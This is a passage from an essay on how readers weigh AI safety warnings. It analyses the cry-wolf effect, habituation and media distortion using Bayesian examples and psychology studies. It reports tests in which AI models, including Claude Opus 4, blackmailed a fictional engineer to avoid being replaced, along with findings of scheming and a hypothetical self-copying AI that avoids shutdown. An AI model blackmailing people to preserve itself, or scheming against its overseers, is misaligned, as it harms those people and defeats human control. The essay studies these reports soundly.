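| 2 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

In a survey of equal numbers of sceptics and believers, average trust would fall from 0.50 to 0.32 after three alarms. The average alone would make the public seem tired of warnings, even though half of the readers had become more trusting.

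Repeated alarms about a single danger can restore some of the sceptic's trust. If a poor source decides at random each time whether to sound the alarm, a longer run of alarms is harder to explain by chance, and her trust recovers to 0.29 after the second alarm and 0.44 after the third. But people who raise needless alarms tend to repeat them. If a poor source always sounds the alarm, the sceptic's trust falls to 10 in 110, or 0.09, after the first alarm, and further alarms about the same danger don't change it, because both kinds of source would repeat the alarm. Even proof that the danger was real would only bring her trust back to 0.50, since the poor source would have warned of it too.

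Whether an alarm raises or lowers a reader's trust in its source depends on how often she thinks a poor source would sound one. Her trust falls if her prior for the danger is below that rate and rises if it is above. For example, if a sceptic with a prior of 0.1 thought poor sources raised an alarm only 5% of the time, an alarm would raise her trust from 0.50 to 0.67. The effect of an alarming AI finding on trust therefore depends heavily on whether readers think careless researchers or publicity-seeking companies announce such findings all the time or hardly ever.

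A reader's trust also depends on what she thinks the alarm is about. She may think AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity but fully expect models to misbehave in contrived tests. Reading the blackmail study as a claim about tests should therefore increase her trust in Anthropic, while reading it as a claim about the end of the world should reduce it.

The example assumes that a good source is never wrong, so one false alarm destroys all trust. In real life, most people forgive a reputable source an occasional mistake. Allowing for such mistakes would make the numbers less extreme, but the two readers would still differ.

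### Strong opinions and trust in practice

Earlier researchers had noticed that people seem to trust messages announcing a risk more than messages denying one. White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, ran two experiments on food additives to look for other explanations. Bad news tended to come as a definite finding and good news as a failure to find anything, so people might simply prefer definite findings. With 235 participants, they separated whether the news was good or bad from whether the finding was definite, and also tested whether people's prior attitudes affected their trust.

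The two-reader example shows why prior attitudes need examining. The believer trusts the source at 0.55 after an alarm and 0.44 after an all-clear, while the sceptic trusts it at 0.17 and 0.64 respectively. If most people in a study already suspected that additives were harmful, the average participant would trust bad news more than good news, even if nobody had a general preference for bad news.

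*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), also in *Risk Analysis*, had a more direct result. People's trust in sources appeared to come from their attitudes to the food, and did not seem to determine how they reacted to the information. People who already held a view used it to judge the source's motives. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern, although people's views about food may be firmer than most people's views about AI.

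Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. The psychologist Paul Slovic had found the same for nuclear energy and attributed it to a principle that trust is easier to destroy than to create. The two-reader example produces this asymmetry without assuming such a principle. A true alarm raises trust from 0.50 to 0.67 and a false one lowers it from 0.50 to 0, because in the example a poor source is sometimes right by luck but a good source is never wrong.

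The closest evidence about AI itself comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project brought together 22 generalist forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's March 2024 summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly people with a record of accurate forecasting, put it at 0.12%.

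The two groups read and heard each other's arguments, and neither changed its view much. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reported that they disagreed mainly about the long-term future and about which side had to prove its case. An article version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*, but it covers the same collaboration and so isn't a second piece of evidence.

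This result supports the Bayesian account's assumption that informed people can hold very different priors about AI and keep them after a long discussion, but it doesn't test the rest of the account. The headline forecasts measured beliefs about catastrophe, not trust in sources. There were only 22 participants, and they took part because they disagreed. They had also heard most of the arguments before, so their responses are a poor substitute for reactions to a new warning.

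### The case that opinions do move

Someone might object that this argument treats a prior as fixed, when people often change their minds about dangers. If priors follow the evidence, a sceptic's distrust should be temporary. As she hears more, she will come to think the danger more likely and start trusting the people who warned her of it.

In Jaquiery's laboratory study of agreement, participants moved their answers about twice as far when an adviser disagreed with them as when the adviser agreed. Part of the difference arose because people who are already sure have little room to become surer. After a correction for this, the difference was smaller but still significant. So people can prefer advisers who agree with them and still learn from those who don't. However, the participants had formed their opinions about dots only seconds earlier and had no political or professional stake in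 them.

The strongest test that participants in the adversarial collaboration found was whether an evaluation group would discover an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought such a discovery would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. Evidence of the same strength would take someone who started at 20% to about 72%.

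Weaker evidence can also add up. Suppose a finding is twice as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and accepts eight such findings as independent would reach about 24%, which is higher than the concerned group's starting point. But the findings would probably share methods, models and authors, so eight of them might count as only two or three independent ones. She would also have to trust the researchers enough to accept that the findings are as informative as the researchers claim, and in the two-reader example her trust falls at the same time.

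If a sceptic hears about AI danger only from one source that she has begun to distrust, each warning moves her less than the one before. Evidence from elsewhere can interrupt this. Suppose that after the first alarm, news from a source she trusts raises the probability she gives a second danger from 0.1 to 0.25. When the original source then warns her of that danger, her trust in it falls from 0.17 to 0.09, rather than to 0.04 as it would have without the news. If the news had raised the probability above 0.5, the same warning would have increased her trust.

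## Warnings heard second-hand, through news and reputation

The two readers in the last example heard the same alarm from the same source. But most readers of AI research hear about a finding through a chain of people, each of whom decides what to leave out.

### From the system card to the headline

The blackmail result first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the company's pre-release tests. Willison quotes the main passage, which mentions the fictional company and the instruction to consider long-term consequences.

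The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* also reported that the model had to choose between blackmail and replacement. It added that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The headline gave no sign that this happened in a test, but the article mentioned both the test and these conditions.

The headline of Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025), presented the threat as a real event. The summary below it called the test fictional, and the full article mentioned the prompt and the lack of ethical options. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that the emails were fictional and that the model had started with milder steps, but left out the prompt and the lack of ethical options.

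Some small changes altered the meaning. The headline of Ynet's *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* replaced an invented engineer with the people who made the model. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the rate as "84% of rollouts". A reader who doesn't know that a rollout is one run of a test can't tell what the 84% is a percentage of.

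The summary sentence in the system card first limits the claim to models in extreme situations with prompts that encourage strategic reasoning, then states that all the versions Anthropic tested "can be made to act inappropriately" to preserve themselves. A post on a software company's forum, *Claude 4's Self-Preservation Tactics Explained in New Findings*, quoted the whole sentence. Quartz quoted only the second half, although it went on to describe the fictional company. Belshaw, in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, told his blog's readers that he had skipped the detail to share what he thought most important.

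An AFP story that Fortune (2025) ran five weeks later left out the most. It reported that Claude 4, under threat of being unplugged, "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer", but did not explain that the engineer and the affair were invented. It did note further down that such behaviour appeared only when researchers put models through extreme scenarios.

The later study of 16 models spread further. Nolan reported it for *Fortune*, the news site Newsmax condensed her report, and a radio station posted the condensed version. Newsmax's headline, *Popular AI Models Will Blackmail Humans in Up to 96% of Scenarios* (2025), is wrong because 96% was the share of runs of one scenario in which a model resorted to blackmail. A reader could easily conclude that models use blackmail in nearly every situation.

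| Report | Headline mentions a test or study | Invented setting | Prompt about long-term consequences | Few or no other options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, May | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fortune, May | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, May | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nolan, June | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AFP story in Fortune, June | Yes | No | No | No |
| Newsmax summary, June | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

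A news story's distance from the researchers was a poor guide to how many of the study's conditions it reported. The Newsmax summary was three steps from the study and only a few sentences long, yet it mentioned two of the three conditions in the table, while the much longer AFP story mentioned none. Journalists left out the prompt most often, perhaps because it takes longer to explain than a fictional company does.

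Leaving out a test's conditions can create a false alarm that the researchers never raised. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI models in ordinary use are prone to blackmail. She reads the full account and decides that the test would have given this result 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. She should raise her estimate to about 7%. Another reader, who also starts at 5%, reads only that a model blackmailed an engineer and takes it for a real event. If she thinks such an event has a 50% chance of reaching the news when the claim is true and a 1% chance when it is false, she should raise her estimate to about 72%.

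When the second reader learns that the engineer never existed, she should return to 7%. She may also feel that somebody raised a false alarm and blame Anthropic, because its name was in the story, even though its researchers had described the conditions and a journalist left them out. Her trust in Anthropic's warnings would then fall just as it would if the company had raised the false alarm itself.

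### What one sitting with alarming articles does

Reading about AI danger changes people's opinions, at least briefly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans about AI before and after they read three articles. One group of 97 people read extracts on catastrophic risks and serious harms, apparently including Anthropic's account of the blackmail study.

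Afterwards this group thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The answers about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to most misalignment findings, were inconclusive. The evidence mostly favoured no change in opinions about who is responsible for harms from AI and whether AI will replace human workers.

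The drop in confidence in testing is awkward for researchers who publish alarming test results partly to show that testing is worthwhile. When Axios asked about the blackmail, Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, said that such behaviour justified robust testing. A reader could instead conclude that researchers had found a danger nobody could remove. But the articles covered many dangers, so the experiment can't show which of them reduced people's confidence.

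The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some worded to make the systems sound human and others worded more mechanically. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. This suggests that AFP's phrase "lashed back" may do less harm than its failure to mention that the engineer was invented. However, Hou and colleagues changed only the style of the neutral articles, and they did not compare reports of the same finding with and without its test conditions.

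The participants were also unusually attentive. They received $16.50, took 38 minutes on average, and had to answer at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly for their responses to count. Someone who glances at a headline might change her mind less than they did, or might change it more because she never reaches the caveats. The only comparison Hou and colleagues made for the group that read about danger was with its own earlier answers, and they did not question participants again weeks later.

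### Hearsay about an alarm

What people hear second-hand about a source's reliability can also change how they respond to its warnings. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) tested this in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*, with three groups of 20 people. Participants responded to more alarms if the experimenters had told them that false alarms were rarer than they really were.

A simple formula shows why hearsay should matter more to a reader than to a laboratory participant. Suppose a person hears that a share *r* of a source's alarms are true, and gives this as much weight as if she had seen the outcomes of *n* alarms herself. If she then sees the outcomes of *m* alarms, of which *t* are true, her estimate becomes:

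$$\frac{n\,r + t}{n + m}$$

Suppose a laboratory alarm is true 25% of the time, but a participant hears that it is true 75% of the time and gives this the weight of 20 alarms. After ten outcomes, her estimate is about 58%. After a hundred it is 33%, because her own experience now outweighs what she heard. A reader of misalignment findings who hears that 75% of AI warnings are true, and never sees an outcome, stays at 75%. If she hears that only 25% are true, she stays at 25%, whether or not that is accurate.

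The participants heard one account from one experimenter and had little reason to doubt it. Readers hear from some people that a laboratory is careful and from others that it is dishonest, so they have to decide which description to believe, and their existing views about AI will affect that decision.

### Warnings that come after safe experience

In experiments by Barron and Erev (2003) and by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), people gave rare events too much weight when they read the probabilities and too little when they learned about the events by trying. People who learn by trying underweight rare events partly because many of them never encounter one. If something bad happens on average once in a thousand tries, about 90% of people who try a hundred times will never see it.

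Readers usually have both warnings and safe experience, because they read about the dangers of a technology they already use. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested the effect of combining the two. Participants chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. The safe button always paid 10 cents. Each press of the risky button had a 999 in 1,000 chance of paying 13 cents and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15.

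Half of the participants got a warning before they started, which told them which button could lose $15 and that the chance was 1 in 1,000. The others got the same warning after 50 rounds and learned that it had been true from the beginning. By round 51, both groups had received the warning and played 50 rounds. In the second study, participants saw what both buttons would have paid in every round, so the two groups had seen the same outcomes. Barron and colleagues excluded the few participants who had encountered the $15 loss.

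| Study | First 50 rounds | Risky choices in the last 50, warned at the start | Risky choices in the last 50, warned after round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (67 people) | Chose, and saw what both buttons paid | 53% | 80% |
| 3 (46 people) | The same, but any loss came only at the end | 46% | 71% |
| 4 (60 people) | Watched outcomes without choosing | 77% | No significant difference |

The order of the information would not matter to a perfect Bayesian. Fifty rounds without a loss are almost no evidence against the warning, because a 1-in-1,000 danger would cause no loss in 50 rounds about 95% of the time. Yet the group that heard the warning late took far more risks than the group that heard it first. Barron and colleagues attribute 70% to 90% of the difference to people giving more weight to a warning that comes first, and the rest to people repeating choices they were used to.

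The late group was not necessarily making a mistake, since the risky button paid about 11.5 cents on average, more than the safe one. But when Barron and colleagues described both buttons in full to another 50 people, the risky one got only about a quarter of the choices. People who had received the 13 cents seemed to find the risk more acceptable than people who had only read about it.

The fourth study is relevant to people who have only watched others use AI. Its participants saw 50 safe outcomes without making any choices, and the timing of the warning made no significant difference. Even those warned first chose the risky button 77% of the time, much more than the groups warned early in the other studies. Comparisons between separate experiments are weaker than comparisons within one, but this one suggests that seeing repeated safe outcomes can cancel the effect of an early warning.

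A person who has used a chatbot every day for a year is in roughly the position of the late group when she reads about AI blackmail, because the warning comes after many safe experiences that were useful or pleasant. Nothing she has read has turned out to be false. If she dismisses the warning, her own safe experience is enough to explain it in laboratory terms, without any false alarms, though an observer who saw only her reaction might call it a cry-wolf effect.

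A reader can reasonably use her own conversations with an AI to rule out common dangers, but not rare ones. Suppose she has ten conversations a day, or 3,650 a year, and none goes badly. If the danger appeared in one conversation in a thousand, she would have had only a 2.6% chance of not encountering it all year, so she can reasonably rule out a rate that high. If it appeared in one in a million, she would have had a 99.6% chance of not encountering it. Her conversations about recipes and spreadsheets are also no evidence either way about the situation in the blackmail study, where an agent with access to a company's email was about to be replaced.

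Records of real products show a similar pattern, although without random assignment. Barron and colleagues describe the stomach drug cisapride, which about five million Americans were using when regulators ordered a prominent warning in 1995. Use fell by 17% among new patients and rose by 2% among those already taking it. People who had taken the drug without trouble may have had good reason to continue, since they knew something about how their bodies reacted to it. Using a chatbot teaches a person much less about what an AI agent would do with her employer's files.

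A strong warning may even do worse than a mild one once people have had a safe experience with the thing they were warned about. Albarracín, Cohen and Kumkale (2003), in *When Communications Collide With Recipients' Actions*, had people read messages about an alcohol-like product that either opposed drinking it or recommended moderation. The messages worked equally well on people who did not try the product. Among those who tried it, people who had read the strict message intended to use it more in future than those who had read the moderate one. By analogy, someone who reads that AI is about to turn on its users, and then uses it without incident, might end up less cautious than someone who reads that agents with access to private data need supervision. However, the experiment did not test warnings about AI, and it measured intended future use, which may differ from actual use.

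People can also become familiar with a product second-hand. According to Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, one of the most consistent findings about warnings is that people are less likely to notice, read or obey them when the product is familiar. But how familiar people feel with a product is only weakly related to how much they have used it. Someone who has seen hundreds of advertisements and jokes about chatbots may therefore treat a warning about them much as a daily user does.

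### Who gains from the alarm

Readers also hear arguments about why a laboratory issues warnings. One charge is that alarming results make a product look powerful and so attract investors and customers. Another is that companies frighten governments into writing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed that people were using dubious studies to scare everyone so that regulation would eliminate openly available models. LeCun was reacting to an Anthropic report on AI-assisted hacking, but his accusation would also apply to the blackmail study.

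The charge has some support from inside the company. The Anthropic researcher whom Willison quotes said the blackmail study was meant to give policymakers something visceral. This gives readers grounds to suspect that the team chose its scenario for effect, though it doesn't show that it invented the result.

Researchers reply that the behaviour is real. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, told AFP, "We're not making anything up." Apollo had found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed more than any other leading model it had studied, and it had advised Anthropic against releasing that version, even inside the company. Although Apollo is an outside group, AI companies hire it to test their models, so a suspicious reader could say it too benefits when people worry about deception.

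Another reply is that a company loses customers by publicising its product's misbehaviour. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, told AFP that deceptive behaviour could hinder the adoption of AI if it became very common. Anthropic also played down its result, concluding that the behaviour did not amount to a major new risk, and Leike insisted at the launch that the company had "ended up in a really good spot". Critics can answer that this is the ideal commercial message because it presents the model as frighteningly powerful and the company as careful enough to be trusted with it.

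Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current in the 1880s is a clearer case of a company profiting from fear. Edison, who sold direct current, backed public demonstrations that killed animals with alternating current, spreading fear of his competitor's product while vouching for his own. Anthropic's study of 16 models did report high blackmail rates for competitors' models, but Claude Opus 4 shared the highest rate, so the study gave readers little reason to choose Anthropic over Google.

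A source's motive can affect how often it would report something alarming if there were no danger, and so how much a report should change the reader's belief, but it does not make a finding false. The table gives three interpretations of the same report, for a reader who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the danger is real. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

| How the reader sees the source | Chance of an alarming report if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Her belief after the report |
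|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Gains from alarm | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Loses customers by raising alarm | 40% | 5% | 77% |

Even a reader who thinks the laboratory gains from alarm should become slightly more worried, because 36% is more than 30%. If she becomes less worried, she must think the laboratory is more likely to raise an alarm when there is no danger than when there is, which is a much stronger accusation than self-interest. Her worry should rise most if she thinks the laboratory is speaking against its own interest. People who agree about what Anthropic's tests found may therefore still disagree about how much weight to give the findings, because they disagree about its motives.

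Hou and colleagues gave everyone in their danger group the same articles, so their results can't show whether people discount a warning when its source stands to gain. The researchers also asked participants about AI and safety testing, but not about whom they trusted. An experiment could measure the effect of the source by attributing the same finding to, for example, a company, a university and a critic of the company.

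### Whether anyone cried wolf about earlier models

The most direct attack on the reputation of AI safety researchers is that their earlier alarms proved false. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the predictions of safety advocates because companies kept releasing models and the world had not ended. At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo argued more broadly that people had also thought trains and electricity would end the world.

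Guo's comparison is weak. Victorian doctors did worry that the speed and shaking of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 feared overhead wires after a series of fatal accidents, but these were fears of local harm, and the fear of wires was justified. The millennium bug, a fault that threatened to crash computers on 1 January 2000, is a closer comparison to AI because people did predict widespread disaster. But programmers had spent years correcting the software, so the lack of widespread disaster does not show that the warning was wrong.

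Roose's charge depends on which warnings count. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November. OpenAI had warned that people might misuse the model and then waited to see, which is different from predicting a catastrophe, but anyone who remembers GPT-2 as supposedly too dangerous to release can call the warning a false alarm.

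In 2023, a report from the think tank The Future Society called for outside audits of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations, and proposed that developers withdraw any they could not prove trustworthy. Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above the lower limit, for anyone to download, and no disaster followed. That limit now looks far too low. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 did not claim that existing models were an immediate danger. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that year that AI would surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2043.

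Much of the dispute is therefore about whether asking for caution counts as predicting harm. People on the safety side say it does not, since it makes sense to guard against a danger that will probably never happen. Their critics can reply that ordinary listeners do not separate the two, and that someone who demands an emergency brake for every new model has, in effect, sounded an alarm each time. The critics have a point about listeners, because people who believe that safety researchers have raised many false alarms will discount the next one, even if those alarms were only rumoured. Bliss and colleagues got people to respond more to alarms by describing them as more reliable than they were, and an unfairly bad description would presumably make people respond less.

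The essay on the ideal person crying wolf, which its writer also published on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, warns against reassuring people that no safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier model. The writer regrets having given this easy answer, because it concedes that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. The essay proposes collecting the predictions of a person or movement and scoring them.

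A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), then average the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose three sources each assess the same 20 dangers. An alarmist source gives each danger a 60% chance, a cautious one 5%, and a dismissive one 0%.

| Source | Score if none of the 20 happens | Score if one happens |
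|---|---|---|
| Alarmist, 60% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Cautious, 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Dismissive, 0% | 0 | 0.05 |

Scoring the forecasts quickly exposes the alarmist. It also protects the cautious source, which gave each of 20 dangers a 5% chance, from the accusation that it cried wolf 20 times. But it barely separates the cautious source from the dismissive one, even after a disaster. If the 5% estimates are right and the dangers are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 will happen, and the dismissive source would then score better. This matters because the argument over catastrophic AI risk is largely about whether the probability is small or almost zero. A logarithmic score would give the dismissive source an infinite penalty if something it had rated at 0% happened, but only after the event.

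No one could score the blackmail study this way either, because the researchers gave no probability of a real case. To build a track record, a laboratory would have to attach a forecast to each finding, such as a 3% chance of a confirmed case in ordinary use within two years, and journalists would have to report both.

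## Habituation to repeated warnings that were never shown false

A laboratory that keeps repeating its warnings could lose its readers' attention even if its forecasting record is excellent. Habituation is a weaker response to a repeated stimulus, and it does not require any false alarms. Someone who moves in beside a railway line, for example, soon stops noticing the trains even though they are real.

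People can become habituated to a warning through repetition alone, without finding out whether it was right. Readers of misalignment findings rarely find out, so habituation could affect them even where the cry-wolf effect, which depends on learning that past alarms were false, does not. Both lead people to ignore warnings, but a break from the warnings or a change in them should influence the two effects differently.

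| | Habituation | Learning from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an outcome | No | Yes, or a belief about the outcome |
| What weakens | Attention to the warning | Belief in the warning |
| After a break | Partly recovers | Stays low until a warning proves true |
| If the warning looks different | Recovers | Changes little if people recognise the source |

Lambropoulos, Yousefvand and Mandayam (2021) make a similar distinction in *Tale of Seven Alerts*, a study of emergency alerts on American phones. They write that repeated false alarms can make people stop believing alerts, while long exposure can make people stop reading them. Their survey tests neither claim, because they showed each participant at most one alert.

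### How attention falls and recovers

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from the 1970s. When a person first sees a warning, her brain forms a model of it. The next time, her brain unconsciously compares the warning with the model. If the two match, she relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning. Each repetition makes the model more stable. During a break the model fades, so the warning seems partly new when it returns. A warning that looks different doesn't match the model, so it gets more attention.

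Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. The participants looked at pictures of computer security warnings for three seconds each and rated how severe they were. Forty warnings appeared four times a day. Twenty always looked the same, and the other twenty appeared with a different change each time, such as a red background or a jiggling movement. The experimenters added new pictures of ordinary software every day to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

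An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Within a day, the count fell by about a quarter of a fixation each time a warning was repeated, or about three quarters over four showings. Overnight it recovered by 0.37, roughly half of the loss. The average fell from 9.1 fixations on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Brain scans also showed weaker responses to repeated warnings, and attention declined more slowly for warnings that changed.

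The overnight recovery shrank over the week in the eye-tracking data, but the brain scans didn't confirm this. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, including Anderson and Kirwan, found that activity in the brain's visual centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

People in the scanner saw only pictures of warnings, so they never learned that any warning was false. The drop in their attention is good evidence that attention can fall even when people don't see whether warnings turn out to be right. But people may look less at a familiar warning just because they remember what it says, and they might still obey it.

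### Three weeks of phone warnings

Vance and colleagues then tested whether people also stop obeying warnings. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students believed that the store had nothing to do with the researchers.

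The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw an average of 71 warnings each, about a third of them for risky apps. At first they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and students whose warnings kept changing refused 76%.

In the researchers' model, each warning lowered the log-odds of refusing a risky app by 0.027 for students whose warnings never changed. Without the effect of breaks, the probability of refusing falls from 89% (log-odds of 2.082) to about 54% (log-odds of 0.165) after 71 more warnings. A break of a day or more raised the log-odds by 0.787, which offsets about 29 warnings, although this estimate is imprecise.

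The 32-point fall among students with unchanging warnings in the experiment could combine habituation with learning from false alarms. Vance and colleagues had checked that the apps were safe, so a student who ignored a warning about her credit card would find no strange charges afterwards, which gave her some reason to conclude that the warning was false.

The comparison between the groups is more informative, because both groups installed safe apps. The fall was 11 points when the appearance of the warnings changed and 32 points when it didn't, and appearance alone can't show anyone that a warning is false. But students who ignored more warnings also had more chances to find out that nothing bad happened, so learning may have added to a difference that began with habituation. The remaining 11-point fall could come from learning, from habituation that the changes didn't prevent, or from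 boredom with the task.

### Cancelled shocks and a long wait for an earthquake

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Mackie's doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, *Warning Fatigue* (2013), describes Breznitz's method. Participants watched a clock that showed when they would receive an intense electric shock, which they had never felt before. The experimenters then cancelled the shock. They measured participants' fear by heart rate and skin conductivity.

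A cancelled threat made people less afraid of the next one, and more so when the cancelled threat had seemed more likely. That looks like learning from outcomes, since the error-correction rule predicts the same pattern. Repetition alone would not obviously explain the difference.

The effect was also stronger when the new threat resembled the cancelled one, as both explanations predict. Each new threat came after a cancellation, so these results can't show what repetition alone would have done.

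Breznitz also found that explaining afterwards why a threat had been cancelled did not restore its credibility. This conflicts with the advice in the University College London briefing note that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond just as well to the next one. Both may be right in their own settings, since a laboratory participant facing electric shocks has more reason to doubt an experimenter's explanation than a coastal resident has to doubt a forecaster's.

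Mackie also reviews two studies of earthquake predictions. Turner (1983) studied people in Los Angeles County who had heard a series of predictions in 1976 of a great and destructive earthquake. Their position was closer to that of people who read AI safety research, because the disaster they were waiting for neither came nor became impossible. Over time they felt less urgency and were less likely to believe that the earthquake was near, but they also became less sceptical of the forecasters.

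That is roughly what habituation without a cry-wolf effect would look like. Turner instead thought people were becoming more realistic. Someone who expects an earthquake next week and doesn't get one should expect it later, even if she trusts the forecasters just as much. Mackie criticises Turner's study for treating the cry-wolf effect as a judgement that the alarm was unjustified from the start. She thinks the effect builds up over a series of warnings.

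Atwood and Major (1998) studied Iben Browning's prediction of an earthquake on the New Madrid fault. After it failed, people thought less about an earthquake and considered it less of a threat. The press had reported the prediction for about a year, so people had both heard it repeatedly and seen it proved false. Mackie notes that Atwood and Major didn't consider the effects of the news coverage.

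*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) studied responses to tornado warnings among residents of the southeastern United States. Neither the number of warnings issued in a county nor the share of them that were false predicted whether people took protective action. This is weak evidence against both mechanisms, because residents' impressions of how often warnings were false did not correlate with the actual figures, and people may not have noticed every warning for their county.

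### Getting tired of a subject

People can also tire of a whole subject, even when each message about it is new. Health communication researchers call this message fatigue. The Social Issues Research Centre in Oxford argued, in a report Mackie cites, that health campaigns built on shock tactics could leave people desensitised and paying no attention. It blamed crying wolf, but people could equally stop paying attention after a long run of accurate advice about smoking or diet, and the report's argument doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

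Mackie tried to measure such fatigue among Australians who live with the threat of bushfires. Authorities warn about bushfires every year, but a major disaster happens only once every few decades. Her questionnaire had separate scales for over-warning and false alarms, and others for trust, scepticism and helplessness. She used it to follow people through the fire season from November 2011 to April 2012.

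Warning fatigue was highest at the beginning of the season and then decreased, according to Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, a summary from the research centre that funded the thesis. If official warnings had caused the fatigue, it should have risen as the season went on. Mackie suggests that newspapers and broadcasters had spent the winter predicting a bad season, so people were already tired of the message when the official warnings began.

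Her explanation is plausible, but she inferred it from the direction of the change and from people's comments, without a comparison group that had missed the winter stories. If she is right, people can be tired of a subject before a source first warns them about it, because of what others have said. A reader could likewise be tired of AI danger before reading any misalignment findings.

### Whether readers meet enough AI warnings

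Whether habituation affects readers depends on how often they meet warnings and how fast their attention recovers in between. Suppose each warning removes 20% of a reader's current attention, and then a share *r* of her total loss remains when the next one arrives. If she meets warnings at regular intervals, her attention to each new one settles at this share of its original level:

$$\frac{1-r}{1-0.8\,r}$$

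The table applies this to two invented recovery speeds. Half of the loss disappears every day in the first column and every 30 days in the second.

| Reader meets a warning | Loss halves every day | Loss halves every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 83% | 10% |
| Every week | 99.8% | 47% |
| Every 30 days | About 100% | 83% |

If attention recovers as fast as in the first column, only people who read about AI danger almost every day would habituate noticeably. If it recovers as slowly as in the second, a weekly story would be enough for a source to lose half of its readers' attention. The scanner results can't show which rate is more accurate, because participants never went more than a day without warnings. The phone experiment included weekends, but it too lasted only weeks, while stories about AI danger can be months apart.

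The number of warnings also depends on whether repeated coverage of one finding counts as repetition. A person who follows the news closely could have seen the 2025 blackmail result half a dozen times in a few weeks, while an occasional reader may have seen it once or never. AI researchers and technology journalists probably see warnings about AI most days, so they are the most likely to habituate.

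Vance and colleagues showed participants more warnings than most readers of AI safety research could ever see. Even their phone study involved about five warnings per weekday, and the scanner study used 160 warning images a day.

### A new story every time

Laboratory warnings repeat almost exactly, but news stories about AI vary in content and severity. One week the story is about a model blackmailing a fictional engineer, and another week it is about an agent breaking into a real server. According to Vance and colleagues' theory, such changes should restore attention. Even superficial changes to the warnings helped in their phone study, where the students faced the same four dangers for three weeks.

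But a reader may only notice what the stories have in common. If every headline reports that an AI model did something shocking, she may decide she has read this one before and move on without learning that the latest incident was real. Vance and colleagues review several older studies of security warnings that suggest people do this. In one, after users had clicked through a computer message many times in quick succession, only 14% immediately noticed that its text had changed. In another, people remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and did the same with new ones, even when the risk was different.

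Making a warning more severe may not be enough to get people to heed it. In a 2007 online-banking experiment, researchers showed people increasingly alarming security warnings, and most still ignored them. Later researchers attributed this to habituation, but the experiment didn't measure habituation, and the participants may have just wanted to finish the task.

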